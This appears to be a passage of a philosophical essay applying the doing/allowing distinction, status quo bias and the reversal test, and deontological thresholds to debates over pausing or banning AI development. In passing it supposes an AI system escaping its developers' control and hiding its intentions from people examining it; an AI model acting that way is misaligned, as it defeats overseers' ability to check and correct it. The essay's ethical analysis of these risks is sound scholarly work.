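Cushman and his co-authors do not regard their findings as a special problem for the distinction, because moral judgments affect how people use many other concepts. In an experiment Knobe describes, a company chairman starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. But if he knows the programme will help the environment and cares just as little, most say that he helped it unintentionally. This shows that the distinction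 between doing and allowing is not unusual in this respect, but a circular argument is no better just because people could make the same mistake with other words.

We can test for circularity by changing how much the person is to blame and seeing whether our description of what they did changes too. If a child runs into the road and dies when a careful driver hits her, he has killed her, although he is not at fault. If a company takes every reasonable precaution and its AI system kills people anyway, the company has still done harm. Our description of the company does not seem to depend on whether we blame it.

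With an enforced pause, however, whether we say the government killed people does seem to depend on whether we blame it. Suppose a government bans a kind of AI system because the system would otherwise start an epidemic, and some patients die because the ban delays a cure. Few people would say that the government killed them. But many would say so if ministers had imposed the same ban because a drug company bribed them. So nobody can use that description as independent evidence that the government is to blame.

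A supporter or opponent of a ban could avoid this circular reasoning by adopting a theory of the distinction that does not mention blame. Quinn counts removing a barrier as doing harm whatever the reason, and Rickless counts it as allowing harm. But the reasoning is still circular if they choose a theory because it gives the answer they wanted.

### One pause described in two ways

Suppose a government is considering a five-year pause in AI development, and everyone agrees about what would happen. If development continues, new treatments will save 300,000 patients, but accidents with AI systems will kill 300,000 other people. If the government imposes the pause, the patients will die and the other people will live. The table describes these outcomes relative to two baselines.

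| Baseline | Pause | Continued development |
|---|---|---|
| The world stays as it is, with today's AI and medicine | No change | 300,000 patients gain their lives and 300,000 other people lose theirs |
| AI and medicine advance as expected | 300,000 patients lose their lives and 300,000 other people gain theirs | No change |

Now suppose that people weigh a loss twice as heavily as a gain. If their baseline is today's world, continued development is worth 300,000 minus 600,000, or –300,000, and the pause is worth zero, so they will prefer the pause. If their baseline is the world they expect, the pause is worth –300,000 and continued development is worth zero, so they will prefer to continue. The choice of baseline doesn't change who dies under either policy. Voters are especially likely to be misled, because they usually hear about such a choice from somebody who has already picked a baseline.

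The change of baseline does not affect whether a developer does or allows harm. Under both descriptions, a company whose system causes the accidents does harm, and a company that voluntarily stops work allows the patients to die, because Foot, Quinn and Woollard classify a company's conduct by how it contributed to the deaths. A regulator that has never restricted AI and leaves developers alone allows the accidents.

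A regulator that bans development is harder to classify. On McMahan's account, it does harm only if research towards a cure counts as protection that someone else was providing. That is easier to believe if we assume the cure is coming, as we do under the second baseline. So our opinion of the ban may determine which baseline seems natural, and that baseline may then determine whether we think the regulator has done harm.

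The framing evidence therefore weakens Andreessen's verdict more than it weakens the case against building AI. If he calls a ban murder because he thinks blocking a cure is killing, he relies on an intuition about governments that changes with the baseline and with whether we already blame them. His charge is weaker still against a company that pauses voluntarily, because it blocks no one. The evidence does not affect his charge if he means only that letting people die is as bad as killing them.

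The experiments do much less to discredit the judgment that developers are to blame for deaths their systems cause, because that judgment does not depend on the baseline and is like those we make about ordinary products. The claim that an enforced pause harms nobody is weaker, because it treats the deaths of patients who could have lived as part of the baseline, and those patients are entitled to a better justification.

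## Status quo bias and the reversal test applied to the pace of AI

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. A voter with this bias may support a pause in AI development because she dislikes losing what she has today, whatever she thinks of the danger, or oppose a pause because she is used to rapid progress and dislikes losing that. The paper discusses treatments that would make people more intelligent, but its method for detecting the bias applies to anything that can increase or decrease, including the speed of AI progress.

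### Mugs, investments and electricity

In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap by raising a card. About half the students should have preferred the other gift, yet roughly 90% kept what they had. This is weak evidence that the students made a mistake, because people may quickly grow fond of a mug, and it isn't irrational to keep something you are fond of.

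William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and choosing whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some were told that much of the money was already in one of these investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. People were much more likely to choose an investment when the money was already in it. Emotional attachment probably doesn't explain this, because the inheritance was imaginary.

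Leaving an inheritance where it is also requires no action, so omission bias could have produced the same result. A survey of Californian electricity customers better separates status quo bias from omission bias, because customers had to name an option even to keep their current service. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the service they already had. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

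The two groups should have made similar choices if they had the same needs, but their needs may have differed, since someone who has lived with power cuts for years may have bought a generator. Bostrom and Ord point out, however, that researchers have ruled out many such explanations in other experiments, including the cost of switching and the effort of thinking about it. They suspect that much of the bias comes from our dislike of losses. Credit card companies apparently understood this when they lobbied for shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

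These studies show that people often favour what they already have, but they don't show which side of a particular dispute is doing so. A supporter of a pause can say that her opponents are attached to the present pace of progress, and they can reply that she is attached to the present state of the world.

### The reversal test

Many people think a safe treatment that made everybody more intelligent would be bad, perhaps because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking them whether making everybody slightly less intelligent would be good. Most would say no. They must then believe that human intelligence happens to be at about the best level, and it is fair to ask them why.

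The general form of the reversal test is as follows:

1. Someone thinks that a proposed change to some parameter would have bad consequences overall.
2. Consider changing the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If they think this would also have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why we cannot improve our position by changing the parameter.
4. If they cannot explain it, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

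The reversal test is based on the idea that a parameter's present value is unlikely to be a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most values of most parameters are not local optima, just as most places in a range of hills are not summits.

Suppose a parameter can take any value from 0 to 100, the best value is near the middle, and things get steadily worse at the same rate on either side of it. Moving 2 points up and moving 2 points down will both make things worse only if the present value is within 1 point of the best. If nothing has steered the parameter towards a good value, the chance of that is about 2%.

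Bostrom and Ord note that the US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to its own argument. In a 2004 report, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It recognized that this seemed to be an argument for shortening lives, but it didn't want to do that either. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, and didn't pursue the question further. The philosopher Michael Sandel is in a better position. He objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a change in the opposite direction. He may still be wrong, but he isn't assuming that the present arrangement is best.

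### Pace, date and capability

The first difficulty in applying the test to AI is choosing a parameter. One candidate is the pace of progress, or how much more capable the best systems become each year. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

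The 64% and the 8% both pass the reversal test on pace, because each group would welcome a change in one direction and so doesn't have to believe that the present pace is best. Most of the prominent people in the debate pass for the same reason. Andreessen wants AI to go faster, and Amodei has asked for it to go slower. Only the 27% need to justify their answer, and only if they mean that slower and faster progress would both be worse.

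Some of them probably mean less than that. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the pollsters' reporters that AI would keep progressing and that the speed "doesn't really bother me". Someone can say this without thinking that the present speed is better than every other. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer; 16% chose it and only 19% said the pace was about right. In 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about changing the pace, which is closer to the reversal test. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, so at most a fifth opposed both.

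But the majority who want slower progress could pass this test and still be biased towards the status quo. Pace measures how quickly the world is changing, so anyone who dislikes change will want a slower pace. A man who hates every new house on his street will say that the builders are working too fast. To find out whether he is attached to the street as it is, we should ask whether he wants more houses or fewer. If he wants neither, he has to explain why the present number is best.

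For AI, the reversal test concerns the level of capability. Someone who wants to keep today's models and forbid stronger ones opposes an increase. Would she welcome a decrease, in which companies withdrew their latest models and went back to those of 2023? If she would, perhaps because she thinks chatbots are already harming children, she passes the test. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why the right level is exactly the one developers have reached. Her position would be particularly suspicious if in 2023 she had wanted to stop at that year's best models but would not go back to them now, because her idea of the best level would have risen with the models.

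This difficulty applies less to a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar set their limit at human cognitive performance, and they could have set it there ten years ago. The limit may be wrong, but they did not base it on what companies had already released.

A third parameter is the date on which AI reaches some important level, such as outperforming people at nearly all mental work. Its present value is the date we now expect. People who want AI to arrive sooner or later than that pass the reversal test, while people who oppose any change have to explain why the expected date is the best one. The test can give different results for pace and date, even for the same person. Some participants in the 2023 debate on pausing wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous. Someone with this view might oppose both slowing and speeding up progress today, and would then have to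 explain why the current pace is best. She would still pass the test for the date, because she wants dangerous AI to arrive later than it otherwise would.

The table compares four positions on the three parameters.

| Position | Pace | Date of arrival | Level of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more slowly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Build at today's pace | Must explain | Must explain | Passes |
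| Build faster | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Keep today's models and build nothing stronger | Passes | Passes | Must explain, unless weaker models would be better |

An opponent of a total halt can therefore put the burden of proof on its supporters by framing the question in terms of capability. Framing it in terms of pace puts the burden on defenders of today's pace, so neither choice is neutral. It seems fairest to use the parameter that a policy is meant to control, which is pace for a slowdown and capability for a halt. The test then poses little difficulty for people who want AI to slow down, but those who want it to stop where it is need to explain why today's level of capability is the right one.

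### Defending the present value

A person can meet the burden by showing that something has pushed the parameter towards a good value. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the human heart. Its size relative to the body is probably about right, because evolution would have weeded out hearts that were much too large or too small. They deny that the same is true of intelligence, because evolution favours leaving many descendants over living well, and modern life requires more abstract thought than life on the savanna did.

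A defender of today's pace could make a similar argument about competition, since companies that build too slowly or too carelessly lose customers. But competition is no more likely to produce the best pace of AI progress than evolution is to produce the happiest possible people, because a company gains a great deal by arriving first and doesn't pay for most of the risk it imposes on strangers.

Rivalry between countries provides a better argument. Bostrom and Ord note that equality is a special case. If a man of average wealth becomes richer or poorer, society becomes less equal, so his present wealth is a local optimum for equality. A government might likewise oppose both slowing its own AI companies and speeding them up, on the grounds that peace depends on staying level with a rival. This would meet the burden if the countries were level and parity did keep the peace. The usual American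 argument is different. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China will gain an advantage, and someone with that fear should welcome going faster.

Another defence is that changing a parameter can take a lot of money and effort, even if the new value would be better. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior to American units, but replacing every road sign and machine tool might not be worth it. Bostrom and Ord think this burden is easy to exaggerate in the case of intelligence, because people would bear it once and enjoy the benefits permanently.

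That answer is less convincing for AI, because a faster pace means more adjustment every year. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worries about losing his job and can picture self-driving trucks running day and night. If AI progress doubled in speed, people like him would have half as long to find other work, as would people in the next jobs to be affected. Slowing down also has costs, such as idle data centres and broken contracts. But to defend today's pace, someone would have to claim that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits both for going slightly faster and for going slightly slower, which would still be something of a coincidence.

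Someone defending the current pace of AI has a stronger argument if some costs are the same for small changes as for large ones. A government may need as many inspectors to slow AI by 5% as to slow it by half, so a slight slowdown may not be worth enforcing. This is a good reason to leave the pace alone, unless the inspectors have already been hired for another purpose.

### Risk and the size of the change

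Supporters of stopping at today's models will usually appeal to risk. A hiker on a ridge in thick fog may refuse to go any further but have no wish to walk back. She has stopped because she can see the ground under her feet but not the ground ahead, not because she thinks she is in the best place on the mountain.

Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify staying at a value that is not the best, but they deny that uncertainty alone is enough. If nobody knows what will happen, things may also turn out much better than expected, so the hiker needs some reason to think the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. More intelligent people might also protect us from dangers such as pandemics, and so might AI. We may also find harms easier to imagine than benefits. Theusch brought up the film *The Terminator*, and few people could name an equally famous film in which AI gradually improves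 medicine.

To show how hard the benefits of greater intelligence are to foresee, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have predicted literature, music or humour. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the tribe would probably have gained longer lives, but that there is no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial cultures seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. His reply is a useful corrective, but most of us would not give up literature and another thirty years of life just because we would be equally happy without them.

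Clarke also separates two dangers of enhancement, and this distinction matters more for AI than the argument about happiness does. An enhancement might work but have harmful side effects, or the attempt to produce it might backfire. If self-driving trucks put Theusch out of work, that would be a side effect of AI that works, whereas a system escaping its developers' control would be an attempt that backfired. Bostrom and Ord largely exclude backfiring because they assume that the treatment is medically safe. We can't assume that AI development is safe in that respect, because that is what the two sides disagree about. So even if Bostrom and Ord's answer to the argument from risk succeeds for a safe treatment, it doesn't carry over to AI.

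The appeal to risk is stronger because an existential catastrophe is irreversible, while a government can lift a pause next year if it proves to be a mistake. If researchers are likely to learn something important about the danger during the pause, that is a reason to wait even when the expected gains and losses look about equal today. The argument is limited, because patients who die during the pause also suffer an irreversible loss. It also supports a pause only while there is more to learn, so it doesn't justify keeping AI at its present level for good.

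Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test tends to give a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. In the invented example with values from 0 to 100, moving 2 points up and moving 2 points down both make things worse in only about 2% of cases. For a change of 20 points, the figure rises to about 20%, because the present value need only be within 10 points of the best.

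The reversal test gives little reason to suspect status quo bias in someone who opposes both a permanent ban on AI and a tenfold acceleration. She only has to believe, as most people do, that the best pace is somewhere between zero and ten times the present one. Someone who opposes both slowing progress by 5% and speeding it up by 5% has to defend a much more precise belief, that the best pace is within about 5% of the present one. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to opponents of a modest slowdown than to opponents of a ban.

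### The poisoned water and the chip shortage

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with objections about transition costs and risk. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel out the damage, and surely people should take it.

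Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident if they do nothing. It would be absurd for them to pour in more of the chemical, or to have brain surgery, to stay as they are. But the result of doing nothing is the same as if they had taken the therapy and the accident had never happened. So taking the therapy would have been good even without the accident.

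The double reversal test generalizes this story:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a parameter and decreasing it would both have bad consequences overall.
2. Imagine that some natural factor is about to move the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to intervene so that the parameter stays where it is?
3. If so, imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to disappear. Would it be good to reverse the intervention?
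4. If not, there is a strong prima facie case (one that holds unless somebody finds a good reason against it) that the intervention would be good even without the natural factor.

In this test, "status quo" can mean the present value of the parameter, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or what happens if nobody intervenes, which they preserve by leaving the water alone later. Anyone who judges it wrong to reverse the therapy has already taken the risks and the burdens of adjustment into account, so Bostrom and Ord think this test is harder to answer than the simple one.

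Suppose a politician opposes both slowing AI down and speeding it up, and AI capability is rising by 10 points a year on some agreed scale. Then an earthquake destroys several chip factories, and the shortage would cut progress to 5 points a year. The government could bring it back to 10 by paying for research into training methods that get twice as much out of each chip. If she really thinks 10 points a year is best, she should support the research.

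Five years later, the factories are about to reopen. With a full supply of chips and the better methods, progress will jump to 20 points a year. The government cannot make engineers forget the methods, so to keep progress at 10 it would need another measure, such as limiting each company's computing power. If the politician thinks such a limit would be a mistake, she has to explain why she opposed speeding AI up before the earthquake. If she can't, it seems she opposed it merely because she was used to the old pace.

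But she could support the limit without seeming absurd, unlike the townspeople with their poison. Many sensible people would want a government to act if AI progress were about to double overnight. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer in other cases. If growth hormone were offsetting a factor that made people shorter, and that factor disappeared, they think it might be reasonable to stop the hormone and keep everyone's height the same.

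By the time the factories reopen, AI capability has risen by 50 points, and researchers have had five more years to work on safety. Doubling the pace then could be much more or much less dangerous than doubling it before the earthquake. The story about the water avoids this problem because intelligence stays at one level throughout. AI capability accumulates, so a person can answer differently on the two occasions without being inconsistent.

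The double reversal test can still expose a bias in someone who thinks the date and the level of capability make no difference, but such people must be rare. Clarke noted in 2016 that no philosopher appeared to have applied the double test in print, although Christian Weidemann had criticized it in a chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics.

### Objections to shifting the burden of proof

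The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to both tests in 2007. He thought people who propose a radical change should have to make the case for it, as those who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that it was real. Bostrom and Ord instead require people who see no reason to prepare for an unknown future to justify themselves. Nordmann compared this to the creationist argument that schools should teach creationism as another unproven theory because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely.

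Clarke rejects the comparison with creationists for two reasons, both of which seem right. Creationists ask for equal treatment to escape a burden of proof, whereas Bostrom and Ord want to place a burden on their opponents. Creationists also ignore overwhelming evidence, and there is no comparable evidence that enhancing intelligence would be wrong.

Nordmann's main complaint was that ethicists were spending their time on incredible futures. One of his examples was Bostrom's suggestion that people take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. That example looks weaker now that the heads of AI companies are asking for time for regulation to catch up. Even so, he was right that the test does not remove the need for evidence. Someone who proposes doubling the pace of AI still has to give a reason, and the test only rules out the reply that the present pace is fine because it is the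 present pace.

Nordmann also said that the simple test forces people to choose between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. This is unfair to Bostrom and Ord, who say that a defender of the status quo can often meet the burden, for example by pointing to transition costs or risk. His objection to treating a human being as a set of parameters that people can improve one at a time is more interesting, because something like it applies to AI. Whether a given pace is too fast depends on how quickly safety research, regulation and retraining are moving. If these all sped up, a pace that is reckless today might become reasonable. Someone who opposes both slower and faster AI may be assuming that everything else stays the same, while her opponent may be assuming that it will change.

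Clarke concludes that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors suppose, and the pace of AI supports his conclusion. The test works best on a single quantity that stays the same until somebody changes it, and when the timing of the change makes little difference to how it affects people. Human intelligence fits that description fairly well, but the capability of AI systems changes every few months.

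### Reasons that do not concern consequences

The reversal test has a more important limit, which Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. They discuss only whether a change would have good consequences overall, and leave open whether there are also moral constraints on how people may bring those consequences about. They mention the distinction between acting and allowing as one consideration that might distinguish the two stages of a double reversal. The test therefore cannot refute the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, because that view is not a claim about local optima.

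Suppose a woman refuses to steal from her neighbour and also refuses to give him any money. She opposes lowering his bank balance and opposes raising it, at least by her own efforts. It would be silly to demand that she explain why his present balance is ideal, because she has no view about the ideal balance. She thinks that each of them has a right to their own money.

A supporter of stopping AI at its present level could make the same defense. She may oppose stronger models because they would endanger people who have not agreed to the risk, and oppose withdrawing today's models because some patients and businesses have come to depend on them. These reasons concern what developers owe to particular people, so she can hold both without believing that today's models are the best possible. If the asymmetry is true, both reasons may be good ones.

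The chip shortage also shows a limit of the reversal test. A senator might welcome the shortage because he thinks slower progress is safer, and vote against spending money to end it. When the factories are about to reopen, he might then refuse to vote for a law that would keep AI at the slower pace, even though the law's consequences, apart from the cost of enforcement, would be much like those of the shortage. He may be biased in favour of whatever happens without intervention, or he may think that patients who miss a cure because of a government ban have a complaint against the government, while those who miss one because of an earthquake do not. An enforced pause is a barrier case, unlike the shortage. Bostrom and Ord can show that the senator's two votes are inconsistent if only consequences matter, but they cannot use the test to establish that premise.

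The tests are more useful against people who claim to be talking about consequences. If the senator had said that slower progress would be worse for the world, he would have contradicted himself by being grateful for the shortage. Anyone who defends the asymmetry by appealing to intuitions about AI should check whether those intuitions are really about novelty. A person who condemns building AI as doing harm could ask whether she would be as troubled by an equally dangerous technology that had existed for a century.

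### When the pause becomes the status quo

A government pause that lasts long enough will itself become the status quo. Barnett centred his case on this in the 2023 debate. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would adopt open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

Barnett compared earlier moratoriums. In 1974, scientists voluntarily paused work on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, but they soon lifted the moratorium. By contrast, a halt to nuclear tests above ground in 1958 became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have lasted in many countries. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for a planned three months, and this became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. A government can also produce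 a lasting halt without announcing one. He pointed out that building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but that nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990.

These examples show that temporary bans can last, but not how often they do, since Barnett chose them to illustrate the two possibilities. His argument about AI is stronger. If a pause is to end when developers prove that their systems are safe, it may last for decades, because an AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Chips and methods would meanwhile keep improving, so lifting the pause would release a larger jump in capability each year, and officials would have a better reason to extend it at each renewal. Other people, such as workers who feared for their jobs, would want to keep it for reasons unrelated to safety. Barnett thought that over centuries people might come to regard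 a world without technological progress as natural and desirable.

He also argued that an indefinite pause would be extremely hard to maintain. The price of computing halves every two or three years, so even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress would cancel out the increase in about a decade. He expected that developers would eventually be able to train a human-level system for around a million dollars. Any country that broke the agreement might become enormously rich. He thought that stopping everyone from breaking it would probably require a world government with intrusive powers of surveillance, whose habits could outlast the pause.

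It is hard to worry equally that a pause will never end and that nobody will be able to keep it going. One reader replied that governments would feel pressure to lift a pause once places with laxer rules began to catch up. Another thought that states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so campaigning for a pause added very little to the danger of tyranny. Barnett answered that if a long pause would fail, that was also a reason not to campaign for it. But this only counts against a pause that has to last. A pause that collapsed after ten years could still have given safety researchers the time they needed.

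The two worries are compatible if they concern different periods. For the first decade or so, a pause might be politically hard to end and easy to enforce, because only a few companies could afford to break it. Later, when training had become cheap, the pause might be popular but impossible to enforce. In that case, governments would have come to rely on it by the time it stopped protecting anyone.

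Other participants objected that a pause need not forbid everything. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons continued to study nuclear physics and build power stations, and a regulator could similarly approve each kind of AI system once experts knew how to make it safe. One participant thought it foolhardy to go without a stop button merely because we might never need it. Barnett did not object to rules that admit only safe systems, and he supported licences for powerful AI. He denied that such rules were a pause, since a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends, so the disagreement here was largely about what counts as a pause. Whether the rules amounted to a permanent ban would depend on how hard it was to get a licence.

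The reversal test is more useful after a pause has lasted some years than at the beginning. By then the permitted level of capability would be familiar, and officials who refused either to raise or to lower the limit would have to explain why it was in the right place. It would be a good explanation that we still don't know how to make stronger systems safe, but not that the limit has always been there. An official could check which reason she was relying on by asking whether she would introduce the same limit today if none existed.

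A legislature can also decide in advance which policy will benefit from inertia. If a pause has no end date, an official has to act to lift it and will be blamed if an AI system then kills people. If the pause expires after two years, somebody has to act to renew it, and it may lapse because the legislature was busy, even though the danger is as great as ever. Someone who fears catastrophe more than delay should prefer a pause with no end date but with compulsory reviews, in which officials have to publish their reasons for keeping it.

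## Whether the asymmetry holds for risks of extinction and for unforeseeable harm

Philosophers usually test the asymmetry on cases in which a few people will certainly die. Critics of building AI fear a catastrophe that may never happen but would kill everybody if it did. Many defenders of the asymmetry think it is overridden when enough lives are at stake. They disagree about how it applies to risks, and one argument seems to show that anyone who accepts it should avoid most everyday activities.

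### Thresholds

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A few would never kill an innocent person, whatever the alternative. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes a more moderate view. You may not kill one innocent person to save two or three others, but once the number you could save reaches some threshold, killing becomes permissible or even mandatory.

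*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) takes Larry Alexander's main worry about threshold deontology to be that thresholds are arbitrary and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. If the threshold for killing one person is a thousand lives, you must let 999 people die rather than kill one, but you may kill one to save 1,000. It is hard to see why one more person should make that difference.

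The complaint about the exact number is not very serious, since no exact minute separates evening from night either. The complaint that thresholds are ad hoc is harder to answer, but the asymmetry suggests a reply. It leaves open that doing harm could be justified. If the reasons against killing have a finite weight, enough lives on the other side will outweigh them. The threshold is the point at which they do, so it doesn't have to be added to the theory separately.

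Both sides in the AI debate can appeal to thresholds. Someone who supports a ban can grant that the ban does harm to patients, as Quinn would say, and argue that preventing extinction justifies it. A developer can grant that building AI endangers everybody and argue that AI will save us from something worse. Häggström discusses an argument of this kind by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because many other things could wipe us out and AI might protect us from them.

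Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If each new model had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 35 releases, because its chance of surviving all of them would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 0.49.

Supporters of a ban can more plausibly claim to meet the threshold at which preventing harm justifies causing it. If the danger is real, a ban would delay cures to prevent something much worse, whereas a developer who risks extinction in order to prevent extinction risks the very harm he wants to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AI would add five percentage points to the chance of extinction and remove six points that come from other causes. With eight billion people alive, the net reduction of one point would save 80 million lives on average, which is more than any threshold anyone is likely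 to propose. But the threshold has to rise with the harm caused. Someone who thinks saving a million lives would justify killing one person doesn't think it would also justify killing 990,000. Most deontologists would require a ratio far higher than six to five.

The developer could reply that the same people face both dangers, so he is not sacrificing anyone for somebody else's benefit. That makes him less like Foot's judge, who would frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, and more like a surgeon, though a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

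### Equal numbers

Most people think that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, even though this means killing one person instead of letting five die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit used this case to argue that the fact that a threat is heading for one group rather than another is no reason against redirecting it.

Kamm answers him with a case in which there are five people on each track and the bystander clearly has to leave the trolley alone. Kamm concludes that when the bystander may turn the trolley towards one person to save five, it is despite the difference between killing and letting die, not because there is no difference. Saving four more lives can outweigh the asymmetry, but the asymmetry still decides the matter when the numbers are equal.

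So a developer should not build AI if building it would lead to as many deaths as not building it. Exact ties are rare, but nobody can show which choice would lead to more deaths. Suppose fog covers both trolley tracks, and the bystander knows only that there are between one and ten people on each. She should surely still leave the trolley alone until she has some evidence that turning it would save lives. The same reasoning supports Häggström's demand that developers show that the risk is small before they release anything.

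Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander version of the trolley problem, later decided that the bystander must not turn the trolley, even if it would kill only one person. Few of us would turn it onto ourselves if we could, and Thomson thought we may not force a stranger to make a sacrifice that we would refuse to make. The philosopher Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such an extreme sacrifice of us, but that we still have reasons to reduce the number of deaths. Thomson's objection does not apply to AI developers, who would die along with everyone else if AI caused extinction. But sharing his passengers' risk of death does not give the taxi driver on Häggström's bridge the right to jump the gap.

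The asymmetry has a stranger result for governments. If a ban counts as doing harm, as Quinn's account implies, then a government should not stop a company from building AI when the ban would harm as many people as the AI would, even though the company must not build it.

Supporters of a ban have a defence against this objection. Suppose you are about to drive over the man trapped on the road to rescue five people, and a police officer takes your keys. The five die, but the officer doesn't seem to have wronged them, because they had no claim to a rescue that would kill somebody else. Likewise, if building AI wrongs the people it endangers, a government that prevents it stops only a rescue that nobody was entitled to attempt. Barnett's gunman has no such defence, because the surgeon he stops was not endangering anyone. The defence works only if building AI is wrong, which supporters of a ban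 have to establish separately.

### Wrongs without victims

A developer might risk a catastrophe that never happens. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but whether she harms him is a further question. We need not answer it here, because any reason against doing harm is also a reason against risking it.

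The strength of that reason is harder to settle. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in multiplying the weight of each moral reason by the probability that it will apply. If the reason against killing someone has a weight of 1,000, the reason against taking a 1% chance of killing them has a weight of 10.

Tenenbaum (2017) argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that deontologists should not multiply in this way. In his example, a man wants to drive his truck across farmland to sell his wheat. Children often run about there, and he could not see them from his cab. Driving across would be wrong, and it would still be wrong during the school holidays, when there are more children. But at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the land, he ought to drive across if he is taking food to a famine. Tenenbaum agrees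 that the danger matters, but he thinks it matters because it changes what the driver is doing. On his view, crossing an empty field is a different act from gambling with children's lives, rather than the same act at a lower risk.

The two approaches agree about a large risk of extinction but may differ about very small ones. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion of us, it would kill 8,000 people on average. Häggström thinks that figure deserves serious weight, but he is not sure that it alone shows that taking the risk is wrong, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

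No plausible theory forbids every risk, since that would rule out using a gas cooker, which might explode and kill the neighbours. Unruh (2020) argues in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that we may impose a risk on others if it is small enough and if having to avoid all risks of that type would seriously limit our control over our own bodies and belongings. This permits using a cooker but not dropping stones from a balcony for fun. Building frontier AI seems to meet neither condition. The risk is far from small if Häggström is right about the danger, and having to stop would not seriously limit engineers' control over their bodies and belongings, since they could still cook, drive and write other software.

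Does a small chance of killing everyone wrong each person? The system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of us. Suppose a factory's fumes give each of us a separate one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. The fumes will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people and the system nobody, but each person faces the same risk in both cases. That risk is fairly ordinary. MacAskill and Mogensen put deaths on American roads at about 100 a day, which gives the average American a one-in-a-million chance of dying that way every three or four days.

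If each of us can complain only about our own prospects, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction wrongs everybody, but only slightly. This seems to leave out how many people are at risk. In an example from MacAskill and Mogensen, you are about to press a button that will benefit you modestly and has a very small chance of killing one person. Then you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. You clearly need to think again, although the risk to each of them is no greater than it was to the one person.

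Some philosophers conclude that we should judge complaints by how things turn out for people instead of by their prospects beforehand, but Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that both approaches have counterintuitive results. The dispute matters less at the level of danger that Häggström believes we face. At 10%, each person has the complaint she would have against someone who pointed a ten-chamber revolver with one bullet at her and pulled the trigger, which is clearly wrong without adding up small complaints.

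Kamm's ambulance example counts against a developer who might defend AI on the grounds that it will also cure diseases and so raise each person's overall chance of a long life. A town is considering an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent the driver from braking for a pedestrian whenever running her over is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in the town would be more likely to survive with this ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to buy it. Unruh agrees, and explains that the reason against doing harm applies to each harm separately, even when a benefit makes up for it. For example, a company whose product causes one type of cancer and prevents equally many cases of another is still responsible for the cases it causes.

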